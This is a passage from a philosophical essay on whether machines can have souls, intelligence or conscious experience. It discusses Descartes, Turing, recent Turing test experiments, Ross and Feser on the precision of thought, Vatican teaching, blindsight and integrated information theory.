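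Many dualists would reject the assumption of laws, because they believe that people make free choices, which no law fixes. But a machine could still imitate a free person, since Block's look-up table could hold that person's replies as easily as anyone else's. A machine also doesn't have to make the same choices as a particular person to be as capable. A mathematician may freely choose to study knots instead of prime numbers, but a machine that picks its topic by rule or at random could still prove theorems that are just as good. The dualist has to say what free choices achieve that rules and chance can't, and Descartes's answer was speaking appropriately and being competent at everything.

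### Could a machine have a soul?

Turing considered what he called the theological objection, which says that thinking is a function of the immortal soul, and that God has given a soul to every man and woman but to no animal or machine, so machines can't think. Turing accepted none of this but answered it in theological terms. He wrote that the objection seriously restricts God's omnipotence, since God could surely give a soul to an elephant. We might expect God to do so only once the elephant had a brain good enough to serve the soul's needs, Turing argued, and the same would apply to a machine. In his view, people who build such machines would no more usurp God's power than parents do, and would be "providing mansions for the souls that He creates."

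*God, souls, and Turing* defends the theological objection, which is commonly considered feeble. Turing's reply to the objection has a gap, because it shows only that God could give a machine a soul, and a believer can accept that and still be sure that He never will.

Cutter tries to undermine that certainty. He assumes that people have souls and that engineers will one day build AGI, which he defines purely by its behaviour and how its parts function. He argues that, given those assumptions, dualists should think there is more than about a one in four chance that some future AI systems will have souls.

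He asks us to imagine aliens who use language, make art and run governments. Their nervous systems process information roughly as ours do, but their bodies are made of green goo with no carbon in it. If people have souls, it would be unreasonable to dismiss the idea that the aliens have them too. An AI organised like a human brain is in much the same position, because it functions like us but is made of different material. Anyone who treats the AI differently from the aliens has to find something souls require that both we and the aliens have but the AI lacks.

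Life is an obvious candidate for what something needs in order to have a soul. Cutter replies that a future AI might copy itself, regulate itself, take in energy and grow onto new hardware. Whether that counts as life may depend only on how we choose to use the word, but whether something has a soul presumably does not. Another candidate is natural origin. Cutter imagines scientists who assemble a human embryo molecule by molecule and bring it to term. The child would very plausibly have a soul, even though it began as an artefact. This example is a problem for anyone who says that no artefact could acquire a mind, because it does not depend on any view about computers.

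In his other argument, Cutter conjectures that a soul joins any physical system that is "fit to possess" one, which roughly means that the system's structure lets it cooperate with what the soul does. A stone is unfit because it has no senses to inform a soul and no limbs to carry out the soul's intentions. He thinks fitness depends only on what a system can do and how its parts are organised. Since the human body is fit, an AI with a similar organisation would be too.

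Cutter also lists the difference that should worry an interactionist most, which is that physical causes might settle everything a computer does but not everything a living body does. Engineers design digital chips so that small disturbances don't change the result, so a soul would have very little opportunity to change what a chip does. This is a reason to doubt that digital computers could have souls, but not that artefacts in general could. If some feature of neurons makes them respond to souls, engineers could try to give another device the same feature, or they could grow neurons.

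Both of Cutter's arguments are speculative, since nobody knows when souls join bodies, if they do. He thinks dualists should be no more than moderately confident that machines will have souls. Because he assumes that AGI will exist, his arguments can't show that it is possible. But claiming that no artefact could ever acquire a mind requires near certainty, which dualism doesn't justify.

### The language test today

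Descartes's language test is less demanding than Turing's. A machine passes it by giving fitting replies to whatever people say, even if everyone knows it is a machine. In Turing's game, judges also have to mistake the machine for a person. A machine that wins the game over a long and varied conversation has therefore very probably passed Descartes's test, but a machine may also pass his test and still lose the game.

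The figure of 73 percent for GPT-4.5 comes from experiments by Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*. The judges, who were students and paid online workers, typed to a person and a program at the same time for five minutes, then picked the one they thought was human. The most successful programs had instructions to act like an introverted young person who uses slang. In a later experiment, judges had fifteen minutes and exchanged nearly three times as many messages. To check that the judges were paying attention, Jones and Bergen included ELIZA, an old program that imitated a psychiatrist. Judges chose it over the real person in 23 percent of the five-minute games and 17 percent of the fifteen-minute ones.

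Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, ran a test in Finnish with no time limit, and games lasted from 30 to 100 minutes. They had predicted the model would fail, because it had been trained on much less Finnish than English and everyday Finnish differs a lot from the written language. The model passed, helped by its command of everyday Finnish. Judges took colloquial language as a sign of a human in 23 rounds and were right in only two.

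Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025), in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, got the opposite result. They also set no time limit, and they ran separate games in which men imitated women, as Turing described, to see how often judges make mistakes when both players are human. Judges identified the man and the woman correctly in only 16 of 37 games, but they spotted the language model in 36 of 37.

| Experiment | Model | Time limit | Games in which the judge took the model for the human |
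|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and Bergen | GPT-4.5 | 5 minutes | 185 of 254 |
| Jones and Bergen | GPT-5 | 15 minutes | 89 of 150 |
| Segersven and Henttonen | ChatGPT 5.2 | none | 16 of 36, with 3 undecided |
| Temtsin and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | none | 1 of 37 |

Temtsin and colleagues suspect that short time limits explain the earlier successes, but this is doubtful because game length made no significant difference to accuracy in their own data, and the Finnish judges had no time limit. More likely, the results differ because Temtsin and colleagues tested an old model and told it to write in formal language. Instructions matter a great deal, as GPT-4.5 won only 36 percent of its games against real people when it wasn't told to play the slang-using character.

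This also shows that judges go largely by style. Most of them made small talk, and they tested the players' knowledge or reasoning in only 12 percent of the five-minute games. Jones and Bergen concluded that the game may measure how human a player seems more than how intelligent it is. The Finnish sample was small as well, so the study could have missed a modest ability to tell the two apart.

Other experiments still find differences. In *Beyond pass or fail* (Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues, 2026), more than 3,800 people compared written answers to questions about short stories. On a scale where 0 means guessing, people scored 1.36 at picking out GPT-4's answers and 0.77 for GPT-5's. A simple statistical model did much better, separating GPT-5's answers from human ones with 92.5 percent accuracy by using features such as punctuation and typing errors. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), people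 judged spoken dialogues correctly about 73 percent of the time.

Imitating a particular person is harder than passing for human. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *Who are you?*, built a system from ten years of one author's private messages and tested it on 20 of the author's friends and colleagues. These participants preferred the system to a friend imitating the author in 7 of 10 rounds, but preferred the real author to the system in 13 of 20. With so few rounds, both results could be due to chance.

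Differences such as too much punctuation or an odd voice don't support Descartes's argument, because he predicted that machines could not give fitting replies, and today's language models give them on almost any subject. He offered fitting replies as a test of whether a machine has thoughts. A defender might object that he required words that declare the speaker's thoughts, and that a machine has none to declare, but the test can't serve its purpose if we must know the answer before we apply it.

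His followers must therefore accept either that some artefacts have a rational soul, if fitting speech proves that a speaker has one, or that a mechanism can produce fitting speech without a soul. Either way, the soul does not stop machines from using language.

No machine has passed Descartes's test of range, since none can yet cope with everything that comes up in an ordinary life. But his reason for thinking none ever would, that each action needs its own organ, has turned out to be wrong.

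### What dualists can say about intelligence

Descartes had a good answer to the definition objection about 300 years before Turing's paper. He named two abilities, said that only a rational soul could provide them, and told his readers how to check. This made his view refutable, and his claim about language has since been refuted. Dualists today can also make their views refutable by naming another ability that machines will never have, or by predicting that neuroscientists will find neurons that fire without enough physical cause.

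They can also define intelligence as whatever the soul does, but then they are no longer predicting that machines will fail at anything.

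## The argument that thought has a precision no physical process has

Interactionists need a mind that acts on the brain. Another argument for an immaterial mind, with roots in Plato, Aristotle and Thomas Aquinas, starts instead from what it takes to think something exact. Ross (1992), in *Immaterial Aspects of Thought*, gave a modern version:

1. Some thinking, such as adding, has one definite form.
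2. No physical process has one definite form.
3. So some thinking is not a wholly physical process.

The "form" is roughly the rule the thinking follows, and it covers every possible case as well as the one at hand. Someone who really adds 11 and 11 is doing something that would have given 44 if the numbers had been 22 and 22. Ross says the same about logic. The inference "if p then q; p; therefore q" never leads from true premises to a false conclusion, whatever p and q are. He thinks reasoning that only came close to this form would not be valid at all.

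Ross says "wholly" because he allows that thoughts may need something physical to carry them, as speech needs sound. He denies only that thoughts are entirely physical.

### Plus and quus

The second premise sounds wrong, because a pocket calculator seems to add. To defend it, Ross borrows an example from Saul Kripke's 1982 book *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language*. Kripke imagines a person who has never done a sum with numbers as high as 57. Asked for 68 + 57, the person answers 125. A sceptic then suggests that by "plus" the person has always meant a different operation, "quus":

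- x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57
- x quus y = 5, otherwise

So 30 quus 40 is 70, but 68 quus 57 is 5. Every sum the person has done fits both operations. Insisting "I meant plus" doesn't help, because the sceptic is asking what "plus" meant. If the person has added larger numbers, the sceptic can choose a higher threshold than 57.

Ross applies this to machines, writing that "the machine adds the way puppets walk." Suppose a calculator has done a million sums and got them all right. Its record fits addition, but it also fits a function that gives the ordinary sum for the first 10^40 years and one more than the sum after that. Even an infinite record might not settle which function it computes, since two functions can agree on all the even numbers and differ on some odd ones. Ross compares this to drawing a curve through points, since more than one curve always fits. He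 concludes that the calculator has no definite form and therefore doesn't add.

Kripke's sceptic concluded that there is no fact about what any person means by "plus". Ross accepts this reasoning for physical processes but not for thought, so he needs a reason to treat the two differently.

### Feser's account of the intellect

Feser (2013), in *Kripke, Ross, and the Immaterial Aspects of Thought*, defends the argument and applies it to intelligence rather than consciousness. By intelligence he means the ability to form concepts, join them into propositions, and reason from one proposition to another by the rules of logic. A dog lacks concepts, and on the Aristotelian view Feser shares with Ross, its desire for food is bodily, as is pain. The desire is about something, but Feser doesn't think this makes it immaterial, because even the phosphorus in a match head "points to" flame.

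Feser separates concepts from mental images. An image of a circle has a particular size, while the concept applies to every circle. Most people can picture five trees in a row, but nobody can picture 5,000,000 trees as opposed to 4,999,999, though everyone understands the difference. He thinks patterns in the brain have the same limits as images. If thinking of circles made neurons fire in a ring, the ring would be imperfect and might equally stand for an oval or a polygon with a thousand sides.

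Feser argues that causes in the outside world can't supply the missing precision. On the view he rejects, a brain pattern means "triangle" if triangles usually cause it. He uses an example from the philosopher John Haldane. Every figure with three straight sides also has three angles, so whatever causes the thought of one causes the thought of the other. Yet having three sides and having three angles are different ideas, and it takes some geometry to see that they always go together.

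The argument allows that people need brains to think. Aquinas held that the intellect always works with mental images, which depend on bodily organs, so Feser is not surprised that brain damage impairs thought. He compares a thought to the content of a written sentence, which isn't made of ink but which we can lose by damaging the ink. He suggests that a thought is a single event with a bodily side and an intellectual side.

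### Do the physical facts settle the function?

An engineer would answer Ross by opening the calculator. A machine that computed quus would need some part that checks whether the numbers are below 57, and an ordinary calculator has no such part. Its construction and the laws of physics determine what it would have done with numbers that nobody typed in. Ross's comparison with curves overlooks this because it considers only the outputs, and there may be more to know about a machine than a short list of outputs can show.

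Dillard (2011) raised a similar objection in *Two Unsuccessful Arguments for Immaterialism*. According to Feser, Dillard took Kripke's example to show only that the physical evidence leaves open which function someone is computing, not that the physical facts do. Ross had already insisted that he meant the facts, and Feser adds Kripke's remark that even an all-knowing God could not tell whether someone meant plus or quus. Neither point proves that the physical facts leave the function open.

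A better defence comes from Kripke's point about faults. A real calculator's behaviour doesn't match addition exactly. If it has eight digits, it shows an error for 99,999,999 + 1, and after enough years its parts will corrode and it will show nonsense. We call these the limits and faults of an adding machine. But what counts as a fault depends on which function the machine is supposed to compute, which is the question at issue. The designer can tell us which function was intended, but only because the designer had a definite thought about it.

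Dillard also pointed to logic gates, the small circuits that make up computers. An AND gate gives 1 only if both inputs are 1, while an OR gate gives 1 if at least one of them is, which looks like a definite physical difference. Feser replies that we need to know the designer's intentions to tell whether a circuit is a working AND gate or a broken gate of another kind. A simpler problem is that the same circuit is an AND gate if high voltage stands for 1 and an OR gate if low voltage does, and nothing in the circuit determines which voltage stands for 1.

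But this ambiguity is harmless in practice. Suppose the gate controls a lift with two doors, and the lift moves only if both are shut. It will do so whichever voltage we call 1. The physical facts therefore determine whether the lift is safe, even though they leave open how to describe the gate.

Evolution can also explain faults without a designer. A heart that stops pumping has gone wrong, although on a materialist view nobody intended it to pump, and perhaps brains have purposes in the same way. Feser answers with an example from the philosopher Hilary Putnam. Suppose that dogs evolved a brain state that helps them find meat. A dog is just as happy with vegetable protein that smells and tastes like meat, so evolution doesn't settle whether the state represents meat or anything with that smell and taste. This is a good reason to doubt that dogs have precise concepts, but it doesn't rule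 out that upbringing, language and correction by other people could make a physical creature's concepts more precise than a dog's.

The philosopher Brian Leftow suggested that the brain and its surroundings together might fix what a thought is about. Feser replies that we could treat the whole universe as a calculator and ask again whether its next output is a sum or a malfunction. If he is right, no physical thing has a form that settles infinitely many cases without exception. So the second premise may well be true if "definite" means perfectly definite, but it is much less obvious that human thinking is definite in that sense.

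### Do people really add?

Judged by their outputs, people are no better than calculators. They make mistakes, lose their place and die before they reach the really large numbers. One could therefore reject the first premise and say that people only come close to adding. Ross calls the cost of saying this "astronomical", and Feser spells out the cost in four complaints:

1. It is wildly implausible that nobody has ever added two numbers.
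2. Mathematics and logic are real bodies of knowledge, and natural science depends on them.
3. If nobody ever reasons validly, then the argument that nobody adds isn't valid either.
4. To deny that we add, we need a definite idea of adding, and having that idea is itself a thought with a definite form.

The second and third complaints conflict with something Ross concedes. He writes that definite forms of thought are essential to reliable reasoning, but also that machines get the same results as we do, "perhaps even more reliably than we do". If imitation adding is that reliable, people who only imitated adding could still get trustworthy results. Likewise, a program can check a proof line by line and reject the invalid steps, though in Ross's view it never reasons. He could reply that somebody has to understand validity before anyone can call the program reliable, which leads to the fourth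 complaint.

The fourth complaint is that Ross's argument assumes a thought about something definite must itself be definite. The philosopher Robert Pasnau found a similar assumption in Aquinas and called it the "content fallacy", since thinking about a red car doesn't make the thought red. Feser answers that Ross doesn't infer one from the other but claims separately that addition is definite and that our thoughts of it are. But Ross's opponents deny the second claim. Perhaps the word "addition" has an exact meaning because of how people define it, teach it and correct each other, even though nothing inside any one person determines how it applies in every case.

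Kripke's own solution, which he found in Wittgenstein, was along these lines. It gives up on there being a fact about what a person means, and says we may credit someone with meaning plus if the community agrees with how they use the word. Feser objects, following Searle, that this works only if we know that we mean "agree" and not "quagree". He thinks meaning addition is a basic mental state that we can't explain in terms of anything else. Kripke called this move "desperate" and said it left the state mysterious, but Feser replies that a mystery is better than a contradiction.

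Dillard published three more objections, which Feser addressed in *Revisiting Ross on the immateriality of thought* (2017). Ross and Feser are right that materialists have no agreed account of what makes someone mean plus, but this gap in materialism is far from a proof that thought is immaterial.

### What would a machine without an intellect get wrong?

Even if Ross is right that machines never add, they still get the sums right. His argument depends on this, because he chooses rival functions that agree with addition in every case the machine will ever reach. The lack of a definite form therefore can't explain a wrong answer, since a machine whose answers were all right would lack it too. The same is true of writing a contract or finding a proof. Ross's argument implies that a machine's success would be an imitation, but it doesn't show that the machine will fail at any task.

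Ross compares the calculator to a flight simulator, which trains pilots even though nobody in it flies. In the same way, a simulated mathematician might produce proofs that real mathematicians could read, check and learn from.

In a footnote, Ross does suggest a difference between what minds and physical things can do. He writes that a brain has a limited number of states, perhaps enough for 10^140 different thoughts. If thoughts were brain states, infinitely many theorems would be beyond us, whereas he believes that people can in principle understand any theorem. But he ignores "accidents", such as how clever someone is, which are what limit us in practice. No person will live long enough to have 10^140 thoughts, so that limit alone would not stop a machine from matching us.

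Feser's definition of intelligence might support a bolder prediction, for example that no machine will ever come up with a useful new concept, as mathematicians did when they began to use negative numbers. If a machine did, one could say that his theory had failed. But he could also call the new concept an imitation, as he did with AI's other successes in his 2026 post on human-level AI.

Feser's readers disagreed about what he was predicting. One had the impression that he expects machines to fall short somewhere, perhaps by never making revolutionary discoveries without human help, and noted that this could turn out to be false. Another, defending Feser, answered that behaviour has "nothing to do with it". A third was willing to bet that nothing will ever beat a philosopher at philosophy. Some complained that language models can't add reliably, but that complaint doesn't fit Ross's view,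 on which a calculator doesn't add even if it gets every sum right.

When Catholic World Report reprinted the post, a reader suggested that most of what we do takes "an action of the brain, but not much action of the soul". On that view, AI could in principle do almost anything that people do by routine. That is sensible for someone who accepts Feser's theory, but it leaves open whether science and philosophy need the soul or only seem to.

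The argument would limit what machines can do if the intellect changed what the brain does. But then neurons would sometimes depart from the ordinary laws of physics, and Feser would need evidence of these departures, which the interactionists also lack. If neurons always follow those laws, a good enough emulation of the brain would say and write the same things without an intellect. Even if thought is a single event with two sides, neurons either follow those laws or they don't.

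### The Vatican on functional and human intelligence

The Catholic Church draws on the same tradition in *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a note from the Vatican's offices for doctrine and for culture and education. The note contrasts two meanings of "intelligence". In AI research the word has a functional meaning, and people often presume that a machine can reproduce the mind's activities as a series of digital steps. Applied to human beings, it means a faculty of the whole person. Following Aquinas, the note distinguishes two ways this faculty works: *intellectus*, which grasps a truth directly, and *ratio*, which reasons step by step towards a judgement.

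The Vatican criticises the Turing test for considering only how well a machine performs certain intellectual tasks. It thinks the test leaves out abstraction, emotion, creativity and people's moral and religious sense. It concludes that AI has "sophisticated abilities to perform tasks, but not the ability to think", and that we should see AI as a product of human intelligence rather than an artificial form of it.

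All of this is consistent with machines having functional intelligence. The Vatican accepts that AI often rivals or surpasses people at producing text and images, and that it can find solutions its programmers did not foresee. It says many researchers hope for AGI, and doesn't call AGI impossible. It also says that AI's logical and mathematical framework brings "inherent limitations", and that no device working only with data can match what people learn from an illness, a reconciliation or a sunset. But it doesn't say what this would prevent such a device from doing.

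The Vatican comes closest to naming a task when it claims that AI cannot "currently" replicate moral discernment or form authentic relationships. "Currently" limits the claim to the AI of early 2025. People could test part of it by comparing a machine's moral advice with that of a wise priest or friend, without knowing which was which. The Vatican holds that only a person can be responsible for a choice, so it would not consider a machine a moral agent even if the machine gave better advice.

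The Vatican cares about the difference partly because it worries that if we equate human intelligence with the performance of tasks, we may start to value people by the work they can do. It insists that an unborn child, an unconscious patient and a frail old person have the same dignity as anyone else. Someone can agree with this completely and still expect machines to outperform people at every kind of work.

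Pope Leo XIV took up the subject in his first encyclical, a formal letter of papal teaching. The Vatican's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026) describes its theme as "safeguarding the human person in the time of artificial intelligence". Leo signed it on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's letter on the condition of workers. Feser (2026), in *Leo XIV contra the new Babel*, complains that social media treated AI as the encyclical's main subject rather than one that gets significant attention. A Catholic can share the encyclical's concern for protecting people whether or not AGI is possible.

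### A definition without a test

This tradition has a definition of intelligence. Feser explains what intelligence is, how it differs from sensation and imagination, and why he thinks matter can't have it.

His definition still doesn't tell us how to find out whether something has an intellect. We credit other people with one because of what they say and do, and because they are human. If a machine said and did the same things, Feser would deny it an intellect only because it isn't human. He might reply that we know computers only manipulate symbols. But by his own argument, physical processes in the brain don't amount to understanding either, and he believes that people understand anyway.

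So Feser and Ross can answer the complaint that they haven't defined intelligence, but only by accepting that their definition sets no limit on what machines can do.

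## Whether conscious experience does work that silicon cannot do

Feser treats pain as bodily and thinks machines lack an intellect. Other doubters start from conscious experience, including pain. "Qualia" are the felt qualities of experience, such as how red looks, how chocolate tastes or how a scraped knee hurts. A system with qualia is phenomenally conscious, meaning there is something it is like to be that system.

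Qualia are private. In strong sunlight, Rapaport sees slightly different colours through his left and right eyes, which he can tell by closing one and then the other. Nobody can compare their own red with another person's in that way, or check directly that the other person experiences colour at all.

The argument from experience is short:

1. Some cognitive task requires conscious experience.
2. No silicon system can have conscious experience.
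3. So no silicon system can do that task.

Experts disagree about whether silicon can have experience. According to *AI and Consciousness*, Chalmers said in 2023 that he was about 25 percent confident of conscious AI within a decade, while the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said in 2025 that AI systems were already conscious. A bigger problem for the argument is that most theories supporting one of its premises undermine the other. Functionalists agree that experience has effects, since they define pain partly by its effects, but they expect a machine with the right organisation to feel pain too. Epiphenomenalists can deny that silicon feels anything, but they think experience causes nothing, so they can't blame a machine's mistakes on its lack of feeling.

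### Zombies and water

A philosophical zombie winces, complains and writes poems about heartbreak just as a person does, but feels nothing. If the laws of nature allow zombies, then no behaviour requires experience, and the argument fails. Many philosophers who discuss zombies claim only that the idea involves no contradiction, not that the laws of nature allow them. Chalmers, for example, has argued that those laws may give experience to anything with the right computational organisation. In that case a silicon duplicate of a person would be conscious, and the argument would fail because silicon can have experience too.

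Suppose engineers built a silicon system that could do everything people do. Either it would have experience, in which case silicon can support experience, or it wouldn't, in which case none of those tasks requires it. So anyone who argues that experience does work silicon can't do has to maintain that nobody could build such a system, and explain why. One possible reason is that silicon can't do what neurons do, which would also rule out replacing a brain's neurons one by one with chips. But that is an objection about the brain's material, and it doesn't depend on any claim about experience.

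People talk about their experience, which is a good reason to think that it has effects. The philosopher David Pearce makes this point in *Humans and Intelligent Machines* (2020) against epiphenomenalism, the view that experience has no effects. He argues that if this view were true, experience could never have led anyone, including epiphenomenalists, to write about it. Epiphenomenalists can reply that the brain activity that causes a pain also causes the person to say "ouch", but then it is a lucky accident that people describe their pains correctly.

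Pearce is probably right about this, but the argument also requires that experience do something nothing else could do. In *On a confusion about a function of consciousness*, Block (1995) compares experience to the water in a hydraulic computer, which calculates with flowing water. That machine would stop without its water, but an electronic computer could do the same calculations without any. Block thought we knew too little about experience to say whether a substitute could take its place in the brain. If he is right, nobody knows enough to claim that some task requires experience.

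### What blindsight patients cannot do

The best-known evidence that conscious experience has a function comes from people with damage to the primary visual cortex, the area at the back of the brain that normal vision mostly depends on. The damage leaves them blind in part of their field of view. If an experimenter flashes something there and asks what they saw, they say "nothing". But some can correctly guess what it was, an ability known as blindsight.

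In the 1970s the psychologist Lawrence Weiskrantz tested a patient known as DB. *Visual perception from the perspective of a representational, non-reductionistic, level-dependent account* reports that DB could point quite accurately to where a light had flashed, though he did much worse when he had to move his eyes there instead. He could also tell an X from an O, and a horizontal line from a vertical one, well above chance, and he did better with larger figures. Other patients shape their hands correctly to grasp objects they say they can't see, and *Unconscious knowledge* describes one kind of success that involves no guessing: walking around obstacles in a room without prompting.

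Blindsight patients' failures matter more for the argument than their successes. *The nature of blindsight* (Derrien, Garric and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment in which a patient known as GY had to give the opposite of the right answer, for example "right" when an arrow pointed left. GY could do the ordinary version of the task without awareness, but he scored no better than chance on the reversed version. Some information from his blind field evidently guided his guesses, but he couldn't reason with it.

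GY also seemed not to know when he was right. When he could bet on his answers, he bet high on only 48 percent of the correct ones. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because *Effects of loss aversion on post-decision wagering* shows that changing the size of the bets can make people seem more or less aware than they are.

Several philosophers and psychologists concluded that experience lets people use information for reasoning and deliberate action. A popular example is a thirsty blindsight patient who doesn't reach for a glass of water in the blind field, although Block doubts that real patients could make out a glass there. Searle drew a similar conclusion from epileptics who have a seizure while driving or playing the piano and carry on mechanically, apparently without consciousness. Since they lose flexibility and creativity along with consciousness, he inferred that consciousness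 promotes both.

Block thinks this reasoning confuses phenomenal consciousness, which is experience itself, with access consciousness, which is the availability of information for reasoning, speech and the rational control of action. Blindsight patients lack both in the blind field, so their failures don't show which of the two they needed. The information about the arrow never reached the parts of the brain that reason, which is enough to explain why the patients couldn't reverse its direction. In people, the information may have to become an experience to get there, but these experiments can't show that it does.

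To separate the two, Block imagined "superblindsight", in which a patient has no experience of the blind field but can use information from it freely. The philosopher Daniel Dennett said he would not believe that someone who could "guess" the words on a page, and even their colour and typeface, was unconscious of them. No real patient comes close to this ability.

Some researchers doubt that blindsight is unconscious. Overgaard, Fehl and colleagues (2008), in *Seeing without Seeing?*, concluded that their patient, GR, had conscious but severely degraded vision. Mazzi, Bagattini and Savazzi (2016), in *Blind-Sight vs. Degraded-Sight*, studied a patient, SL, who was accurate only when she reported at least a little awareness on a graded scale. When she had to choose between "seen" and "guessed", she apparently counted her faintest experiences as guesses. All eight patients in a recent study,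 *Eye metrics often reflect visual conscious awareness, conscious content, and neural processing*, reported some vision or other sensation in the blind field at least occasionally. However, Derrien and colleagues note that patients choose between two options better than they detect whether anything was there, even after statistical corrections, and that a shift in what people are willing to call "seeing" doesn't fully explain this.

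If the sceptics are right, blindsight isn't vision without experience, and perhaps human vision always involves some experience. That would still tell us little about machines. A camera and a short program can tell an X from an O, and one more line of code would reverse the program's answers. So even if GY needed experience for the reversed task, the task itself doesn't require it. Anyone using blindsight to argue against machine intelligence needs a task that the patients fail and that no mechanism could do without experience, and these experiments don't include one.

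### Pearce's binding argument

Pearce gives the most direct argument that digital computers will fall short because they lack experience. He starts from the binding problem. When someone watches a red ball bounce, separate groups of neurons process its colour, edges and motion, yet the person experiences one ball in one scene. No single place in the brain brings all these features together, and Pearce doesn't think neurons firing at the same time can explain the unity. If each neuron had a speck of experience, we would have only "mind dust". He compares the idea that these specks could merge to 1.3 billion Chinese people holding hands and suddenly becoming a single mind.

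His argument can be put this way:

1. Full-spectrum superintelligence requires mastery of the subjective side of the mind as well as the formal side.
2. Only a system that binds features into a single experience can master the subjective side.
3. Digital computers cannot bind features in this way.
4. So no digital computer will ever have full-spectrum superintelligence.

Pearce's explanation of binding is a conjecture about quantum physics. A quantum system can be in a combined state that isn't just the sum of separate states of its parts, and he suggests that such states unify experience. The usual objection is that the brain, being warm and noisy, would destroy them within about a millionth of a billionth of a second. Pearce accepts that figure for the sake of argument and suggests that experience is a very rapid series of these states, which seems continuous in the way a film does. He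 predicts that sensitive enough instruments would find states in the brain that match the objects a person perceives, where most scientists would expect noise. The conjecture is testable in principle, but nobody has the instruments, and Pearce admits that for now it is little more than "philosophical hand-waving".

Computers can already do a practical kind of binding. The software in a driverless car has to link a particular shape, speed and direction to the same cyclist. It can store them in one record and update it as new data arrive. This doesn't require the car to experience a cyclist. Pearce would say that the record isn't a bound experience, and he may well be right. But he also thinks that binding helps animals act in a fast-changing world, and his evidence is that a bumblebee easily outperforms an advanced walking robot in open country. That example compares only present abilities,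 and better sensors and software might close the gap without any experience.

Pearce's quantum conjecture wouldn't rule out machine intelligence in principle either. An ordinary computer can calculate anything that a quantum computer can, though sometimes too slowly to be useful. Engineers can also build quantum computers, and Pearce allows that a non-biological one might have a unified mind centuries or millennia from now. His main answer to the objection that a Turing machine could simulate the brain is that we have no idea how to program a unified self, which is a limit of known methods.

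Pearce's remaining claim is that superintelligence includes mastery of the subjective side of the mind. He argues that general intelligence can't be narrower than human intelligence, and that people spend much of their lives exploring and trying to change how they feel. He says an unfeeling machine would no more be generally intelligent than a person who could never grasp basic arithmetic. But a person who can't grasp arithmetic gets sums wrong, and it is harder to say what the machine would get wrong. Pearce suggests that it could not explain what qualia are. Nobody else has explained them either, and we would have to judge a machine's theory of qualia by the evidence, as we do with people's theories.

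### Intelligent but not conscious

Some of the best-known scientists who doubt that computers can be conscious accept that they can be intelligent. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth (2025) argues that consciousness probably depends on being alive, and that AI is unlikely to become conscious on its current path. But he defines intelligence by what a system can do, and quotes Legg and Hutter's definition with approval. In his essay *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, he associates intelligence with doing and consciousness with being, and accepts that AI systems already have some form of intelligence.

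Seth thinks that consciousness might be useful, or even necessary, for some forms of intelligence, which seems to be the premise the argument needs. But he adds that the two are plausibly independent, both logically and under the laws of nature, even if they go together in existing creatures. His own example is regret, an experience that requires intelligence, because a creature that feels regret rather than disappointment presumably has to be able to compare plans and think about their consequences. He also points out that Turing saw a mystery in consciousness but did not think we had to solve it before asking whether machines can think.

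Supporters of integrated information theory go further than Seth in denying consciousness to computers. The theory assigns every physical system a quantity called Φ (phi), which roughly measures how much the causal powers of the whole exceed those of its separate parts. A system whose Φ is zero has no experience. Φ depends on how the parts physically affect one another, so two systems can do exactly the same thing and still differ in experience.

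The theorists illustrate this with very small circuits. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022) presents three systems of three on-off units each, all of which send a signal after counting eight inputs and go through equivalent sequences of internal states. But their wiring differs, so one forms a single whole with a high Φ while another splits into two fragments with hardly any. *Only what exists can cause* (2022) describes a unified system of four logic gates and a simple computer of 117 gates that simulates it. The computer does everything the four gates do, but as a whole it has no integrated information.

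In *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024) write that AGI seems to be within reach. They conclude from integrated information theory that a computer could simulate our behaviour, perhaps even by simulating our neurons, without having our experience. Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025), in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*, explain why the theory separates behaviour from experience. A circuit whose signals only move forward, with no loops, has zero Φ, the theory's measure of consciousness. Yet such a circuit can produce the same outputs from the same inputs as any circuit with loops, though it may need many more parts. So if the theory is true, a system without consciousness could produce any behaviour that a conscious one does.

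Many critics find it hard to accept integrated information theory's claim that two systems could behave identically but differ in conscious experience. *Making Sense of Consciousness as Integrated Information* (2018) objects that a person's experience could then change or fade without the person noticing, as long as the brain went on functioning in the same way. Another objection is that no behavioural experiment can test such a theory, though *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025) describes that issue as still under debate. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) questions calculating Φ, the theory's measure of integrated information, from a computer's hardware, because other ways of dividing up the machine might capture its organisation better.

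Integrated information theory doesn't help the argument from experience. If the theory is true, machines don't need experience to match us. If it is false, critics lose one of their main scientific reasons for denying that silicon can have experience. The roboticist Murray Shanahan (2015), in *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence*, recommends waiting until human-level AI exists before deciding whether to call it conscious, which makes sense only if building it doesn't depend on the answer.

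### Knowing what pain feels like

According to the definition objection, anyone who argues that machines cannot match human intelligence must name a task that machines will fail. Pain is a hard case for this objection because knowing what pain feels like seems to be a kind of knowledge, and a machine that feels nothing would presumably lack it.

The philosopher Frank Jackson made a similar point about colour in 1982. He imagined Mary, a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour vision but has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room. When she leaves and sees something red, she seems to learn what red looks like. David Lewis replied that she learns no new fact but gains the ability to recognise, remember and imagine the experience of red.

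If Lewis is right that knowing what pain feels like is an ability, then we can test for it. We could ask a machine which of two injuries hurts more, whether a patient's vague complaint sounds like a damaged nerve or a strained muscle, or how to describe a toothache so that readers wince. People have written a great deal about pain, and a machine can learn from it, much as people blind from birth learn that orange is closer to red than to blue. It may do worse where people have never found the right words, but those would be ordinary mistakes that more evidence about people's bodies and behaviour might correct.

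The few people born unable to feel pain often burn or cut themselves badly without noticing, so a lack of pain can show in behaviour. But these people also lack the warning that normally comes with pain, and a machine can have a warning system whether or not it feels anything. Rapaport describes a computer terminal with a pressure sensor and a friendly operating system. If a user hits the terminal, the system turns curt, and the next day it greets that user coldly and complains that the blow hurt. He points out that engineers could build this with existing technology. We still wouldn't know from the terminal's behaviour whether it had felt pain.

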